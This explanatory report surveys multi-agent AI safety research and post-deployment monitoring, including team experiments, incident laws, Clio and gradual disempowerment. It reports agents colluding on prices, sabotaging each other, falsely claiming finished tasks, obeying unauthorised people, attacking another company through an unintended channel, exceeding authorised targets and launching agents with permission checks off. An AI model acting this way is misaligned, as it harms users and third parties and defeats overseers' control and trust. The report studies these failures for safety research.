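In the sepsis task, the researchers told the agents to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, which brings the average to at least $1,445.

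More capable models did not reliably choose better in teams. Teams of Mythos Preview agents caught sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than single agents did, the largest gap of any model. On the news task, the same model had the smallest gap, 3 points. A developer could not have predicted either result from the other, or from how the model behaved on its own.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried many changes to the teams. Adding a group chat did not reliably help. Neither did telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety, or having agents review one another's work, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the whole system's safety requirements and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought teams close to single-agent behaviour in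 every case except Opus 4.6 on the news task, where a gap of 8 points remained.

The researchers attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, discover that it harmed patients, or fix it once they knew. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but only 4 points higher after a statistical adjustment for these three behaviours. This evidence is suggestive, but an AI model labelled the transcripts and knew how each run had ended. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

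Awareness of the safety goals and authority to act on them therefore seem to close most of the gap, at least for Claude models on these tasks. To check whether any mention of safety would have worked, the researchers also included single agents with extra safety instructions in the comparison.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, cites Shen and colleagues' results to support the view that alignment doesn't carry over from individuals to groups. But Großmann concedes that no such study has established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. Opus 4.1 clearly wasn't, since it scored 5.16 out of 7 on the painkiller task when working alone. Perhaps the teams exposed a weakness already in the model. If so, better training might remove it. The Opus 4.5 results partly suggest this, but the Mythos Preview results suggest that developers can't count on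 it. This objection weakens the claim that well-aligned agents can form a badly aligned team, but the single-agent test still gave too favourable a picture of the team, whatever the cause.

### Prices, pooled facts and conflicting instructions

Anthropic has also studied agents with separate interests, rather than a team working for one company. In one experiment, between three and eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price and resold it, each trying to maximise its own profit. In theory, competition should push the price down towards cost. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. Matching alone would be weak evidence of collusion, because honest competition also leads identical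 sellers to a single price, so the important question is whether that price stays well above cost.

Other simulations produced collusion too. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 simulated business runs, against 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 may have colluded more often because it interacted much more with the other agents. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, found that sellers' agents could drift into keeping prices high without being told to. Warnings against collusion often failed to stop this when it was still profitable and carried no penalty in the simulated market.

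Anthropic then tested whether agents can pool information. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four had favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were divided among them. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, and groups running on other models in 17% to 36%. Choosing at random would have given 50%, so for most models the discussion reinforced the wrong choice.

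Making agents trust one another more would not be a safe fix. In a separate test, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As that source lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. An agent needs to trust a lone honest colleague and distrust a lone liar, so testing only the first skill could reward gullibility, and testing only the second could reward stubbornness.

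In one experiment, three copies of a model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. With every model tested, the agents began to sabotage one another's work. Across 120 four-hour runs per model, the conflict ended in a truce in 98% of runs with Mythos 5, while in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 it ended by force or was never settled.

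However, an evaluator who counted only how many runs ended in a truce would miss two problems. In some Mythos runs, one agent won by locking the others out and only later reversed this and made peace. In several others, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up the task their own users had set them.

### Agents in a live setting

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave up experimental control for realism. In February 2026 they set up six agents with email accounts, a chat server, persistent memory and broad control over their own computers. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

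The paper describes eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information, and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. Some reported that they had finished a task when they had not. One agent reset its email system to protect a secret a stranger had shared with it, and so lost access to its own mail.

The study shows that such failures can happen, but the researchers did not try to estimate how often. They also ignored the software's security advice against letting untrusted people contact an agent directly. People started most of the agents' actions, and many of the failures arose in interactions between a person and an agent, so the study offers less evidence about groups of agents than its setting might suggest.

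Agents have also coordinated in tests that weren't designed to study coordination. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson discusses OpenAI's disclosure in August 2026 that agents taking a cybersecurity test had attacked another company, Hugging Face, and communicated through an unintended channel. In its reasoning, one agent cited its peers already taking part. But Anderson notes that agents probably found the channel only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it isn't clear how much worse being in a group made their behavior. OpenAI had also switched off its usual monitoring for these tests.

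### How far developers test for this

Before releasing a model, developers publish a system card, a long report on its abilities and safety tests. In August 2026, Anderson found only two examples of multi-agent evaluation in these cards: some basic capability tests in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, and Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a section on teams of agents under capabilities. Anthropic compared teams with a single agent at reconstructing computer programs and measured score, speed and cost. A team of five passed 60% of the hidden tests in half the time one agent needed. The card's long alignment assessment has no section on teams, but it reports very rare cases in which the model started other agents with their permission checks turned off.

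OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident with a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task exceeds the limits it was given. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases without the usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. That is a large improvement in how a model behaves when it gets stuck, but it is weaker evidence about how an agent behaves when it can see its peers already breaking the rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

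Independent tests don't yet fill this gap. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 sets of safety tests for agents and found that most use closed, artificial environments, and that the realism of the environment affects how safe a model appears. The researchers also ran twelve models through four of these sets and compared the resulting rankings. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. None of the four sets covered multi-agent risks, but if rankings differ this much for single agents, one test of a group is unlikely to establish how safe the group is.

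### Simulations and real deployments

Researchers can repeat a simulation and change one thing at a time, which they can't do with a live market. Huang and colleagues kept the agents' roles, instructions and goals fixed and varied only how they interacted, for example who could talk to whom or which agent appeared to have authority. If the outcome changes in such a test, the interaction caused it.

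Most of the experiments above used copies of one model with nearly identical instructions, which makes them less realistic. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different histories and come from different developers. Simulations with copies therefore probably overstate how often agents make the same mistake at once. They may also understate how often agents misunderstand each other when different companies have trained them in different ways.

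Hammond and colleagues called for studies of how well simulations match real deployments. A practical way to begin is to reproduce, under controlled conditions, a failure that has already happened. Anthropic based its experiment with conflicting instructions on behaviour it had seen in real use, so there is good reason to think the problem exists outside the laboratory. The experiment can show which models handle such a conflict better, but researchers can learn how often agents receive conflicting instructions in practice only by studying deployed systems.

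## Tracking effects on society after release

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting evidence on how people use an AI system after its release and what effects it has. It can reveal uses and harms that nobody thought to test for. But different organisations hold different parts of the evidence.

### Who holds the evidence

| Kind of evidence | Example | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Model integration and usage | Which applications run on a model and how many requests they send | The model's developer, or the cloud company that hosts it |
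| Application-level usage | What students ask a tutoring application to do | The company that runs the application |
| Impacts and incidents | A patient who receives the wrong dose, or a fall in exam results | Hospitals, schools, insurers, journalists, regulators and the people harmed |

A developer that runs its own chatbot can see how much people use the model and what they use it for. It sees less when another company builds an application on the model, and almost nothing when someone runs a downloaded copy privately. The consequences of use are harder to trace. For example, a hospital may know that a patient received the wrong dose but not that an AI system wrote the doctor's notes. The developer may have a record of the request but never hear about the patient.

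### How a developer can study conversations without reading them

Conversation logs show in detail how people use a chatbot, but they are full of private information, and there are far too many for staff to read. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described a system that Anthropic built to deal with both problems. AI models process the conversations, and analysts see only the results:

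1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. A long exchange about a damp flat, with names and an address, might become "asks for help writing to a landlord".
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries with similar numbers. A model then writes a title and description for each group.
3. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, because a description of three people's conversations might identify them. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from such summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum. Another model removes any group whose description still contains private information.
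4. Analysts see the remaining groups and their sizes, and can compare them by features such as language.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the correct categories with 94% accuracy. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final descriptions. Anthropic ran both the test and the audit itself, and Clio has no mathematical guarantee of privacy.

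Grouping conversations can reveal misuse that is not visible in any single one. Anthropic used Clio to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines. But Clio drops small groups to protect privacy, so it could miss a danger that involves only a handful of users.

### Signs of disempowerment in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to a social harm. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows what somebody values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. A conversation counted as having severe potential to distort a user's view of reality if, for instance, the model confirmed a delusion.

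The sample was 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

Severe potential to distort reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements and severe potential to distort actions were rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

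The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message written by the model and immediately regretted it.

These rates are rough. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, and small errors matter when the harm is rare. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe (an invented figure), about 750 of the roughly 1,140 conversations behind the reported rate of 0.076% would be false alarms. The screening step also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, which would make the rates too low.

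The researchers saw each conversation separately, so they could not follow a person over time or learn about regrets the person expressed elsewhere. Other chatbots have different users and behave differently, so their rates may differ.

To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues rated more than 500,000 older conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with the sharpest increase around the release of new Claude models. The data can't show whether the new models caused the increase, users became more willing to confide in the chatbot, or different people started leaving ratings.

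Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. A developer that relied on approval or complaints to find harm would therefore miss cases where the people affected were satisfied.

### Counting agents' tools from outside

Outsiders can study software that anyone can download, even though they can't read a developer's logs. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) reports work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools all use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to other software, such as a calendar or a payment service. A model sorted them by whether they let an agent read information, analyse it, or act on the outside world.

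Tools for acting rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the sixteen months. Most tools were for software development, but the number of packages that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This matters to financial regulators, and the institute has worked with the Bank of England on the monitoring. Public tools can also give early warning. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did.

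The study is better at measuring what agents could do than what they did. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 packages, and a download doesn't show that anyone used the tool. An agent can use the same web browser tool to book a train or to commit fraud, and the download count would be the same. The method will also stop working if agents start to write their own tools as they need them. In February 2026, 62% of new packages already showed signs that AI had helped write them, up from 6% in January 2025.

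### What developers must report

Governments have begun to require reports of serious incidents. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to report such incidents. The first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

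California's law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced AI models ("frontier models") to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). An official analysis for the California Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also submit summaries of their risk assessments every quarter, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

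New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar but has a shorter deadline of 72 hours, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its starting date as 1 January 2027. Both states' laws also give the public a way to report incidents.

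Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York's approach misses two growing sources of risk, agents and open models. The law selects models largely by the computing power and money used to train them, but an agent's danger also depends on its tools, its autonomy and where people deploy it. Anyone can download an open model and run it where the developer can't see how it is used. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that open models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang want the companies that adapt and deploy models to have reporting duties too.

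Lawmakers anticipated part of this criticism. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that in New York, a developer reporting an incident with a model that an outsider has modified may describe the limits of what it knows. This is fair to the developer, but the state still doesn't get the facts the developer lacks. In SB 53, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), California's lawmakers acknowledge that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

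### Reports from individuals

Most of the harms that Sharma and colleagues looked for would not count as critical safety incidents. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose collecting complaints about one AI system from anyone it affects, looking for patterns in them, and deciding in advance which patterns would trigger action. For example, if many doctors reported that an AI note-taker made mistakes with medicines taken on a schedule, their hospital could warn other staff and the manufacturer.

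Informal reports from users exposed a fault in ChatGPT in April 2025. After OpenAI updated the underlying model, users complained online that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues point out that this fault was widespread and made for popular posts, whereas one that affects few people and is dull to read about may never attract attention. Existing databases of AI incidents don't solve this, because they mostly collect news stories about many different systems.

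A pile of reports can still mislead. The number received is:

reports = uses × harm per use × share of harms reported

Suppose a hypothetical AI system has 10 million conversations in its first year and harms someone in 1 of every 10,000. If 5% of those 1,000 harms are reported, there are 50 reports. The next year, the developer halves the rate of harm to 1 in 20,000, but use grows to 40 million conversations and press coverage raises the share of harms reported to 10%. There are now 2,000 harms and 200 reports. Reports have quadrupled and total harm has doubled, although each conversation is half as risky.

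To interpret the count of reported incidents, an analyst needs to know how much the model is used, which the developer may keep secret, and what share of harms gets reported, which usually nobody knows. New York's rules don't seem to help much with either. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a report contains the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, likewise conclude that California will need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

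The US system for reporting vaccine side effects, one of the models for Dai and colleagues' proposal, deals with part of this problem by comparing reports of a condition with its normal frequency. Unusually frequent reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, for instance, are a reason to investigate. Many AI harms have no known normal frequency to compare with. Few people know how often users of a chatbot would have ended a relationship or embraced a conspiracy theory if they hadn't used it.

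### Political information and the missing comparison

Even complete records of how people use AI would not show how it changes a society. Research cited by Metaxa and Engler (2026) in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* found that 13% of eligible voters used chatbots for information about the 2024 UK election in the week before it. By March 2026, 46% of Americans in one poll said they used AI to get news at least occasionally. These figures show that chatbots could matter politically, but not whether anyone voted differently because of them.

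The effect of chatbots on how people vote is hard to measure, partly because there is no good comparison group. People who consult a chatbot may be younger or more interested in politics than other voters, so they might have voted differently anyway. Comparing users with non-users also fails if the effect spreads to non-users, who may read an article that a journalist researched with a chatbot or hear a chatbot's answer from a friend. If AI shifts everyone's opinions equally, comparing the two groups will not reveal the shift.

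Some effects may also take years to appear. A gradual loss of trust in newspapers would not show up in any one week's logs, and by the time researchers notice it, the evidence they need may be gone. Chatbots give different answers to different people, and companies change the models often. Metaxa and Engler point out that researchers usually can't find out afterwards what a chatbot told people before an election.

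Researchers have proposed asking many chatbots the same political questions every day or week and keeping the answers. If one company's chatbot began to give wrong voting dates in March, researchers would have a record of the change and could look for effects after it. But the record would contain only answers to the researchers' questions, and a voter with a long chat history might have seen something else. Researchers would still need to combine the records with surveys or experiments on voters.

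Experiments suggest why tracking effects after release could be worthwhile. In one project that Metaxa and Engler describe, further training and better instructions made models more persuasive on political issues but less accurate. In another experiment, people who researched political issues with a chatbot gained as much knowledge as those who used Google. Whether chatbots leave voters better or worse informed therefore depends partly on what voters would have used instead.

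### Measuring resilience

The second example in Shevlane and colleagues' list of limitations was that society might prove less resilient to AI than people expected. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, proposed a way to measure this for a whole country. An assessor chooses a risk, such as cyberattacks, and collects indicators in three categories:

- Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a country easier to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services.
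- Coping capacity covers the immediate response, including emergency services and stocks of medicine.
- Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training security specialists or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

A developer could then set stricter safeguards where defences are weak. This would be hard to do for a model released worldwide, and impossible to enforce for one that anyone can download.

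Gandhi and colleagues used the framework to assess how resilient Australia is to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological attacks. They found specific weaknesses, such as no requirement to screen synthetic DNA before sale. But they did not attempt an overall score, because they had no standard for how resilient a country should be and no comparable assessments of other countries.

The indicators also conflicted. An international index placed Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, yet only 15% of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. Another index ranked the country's healthcare capacity fifth in the world, although Australia had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Some substitutes for missing data were weak, such as the number of Australian software developers on GitHub in place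 of the number of cybersecurity professionals.

The trial is useful mainly for identifying things to fix. It could not establish how much damage a given model would do in Australia, and national averages are little help in judging whether a particular hospital can restore its computers from backups.

### Gradual disempowerment

The Australian trial considered attacks, which have a beginning and a recognisable victim. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without an attack and without any AI system disobeying its user. It is the strongest case that a whole society could be harmed even if every model passes its tests.

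The argument's premise is that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do most work better and more cheaply, companies have a reason to replace their staff, and those that refuse may lose business to rivals. A government that gets most of its money from taxing AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens content. Those companies may also have more influence over the laws meant to restrain them. People could still vote, but they would have less power to enforce the result.

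The main reply is that AI systems that really serve their users would help them avoid this outcome. Such systems could warn people early, explain which policies would protect them and help them organise. People can also keep power without working, as pensioners do through their votes and savings.

Both points have some merit, but even if every company is warned of the danger, each may still replace its workers to keep up with the others. And pensioners live in countries that still depend on other people's work. The disagreement is therefore largely about two questions that testing a model can't settle: whether voting and property rights would survive once institutions no longer needed human labour, and whether people could agree on protections before then.

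There is little direct evidence of these effects yet. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest that in an early stage, people working with AI could produce work that no longer reflects their own values, yet outcompete people working alone. The researchers' study of individual conversations doesn't test this. Stein describes the structural risks of agents as mostly theoretical so far.

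Researchers could watch for broader signs of AI's effects on society, such as a fall in the share of national income paid as wages or in the share of tax revenue that comes from work. But trade and tax policy also affect these figures, and researchers have no world economy without AI to compare them with.
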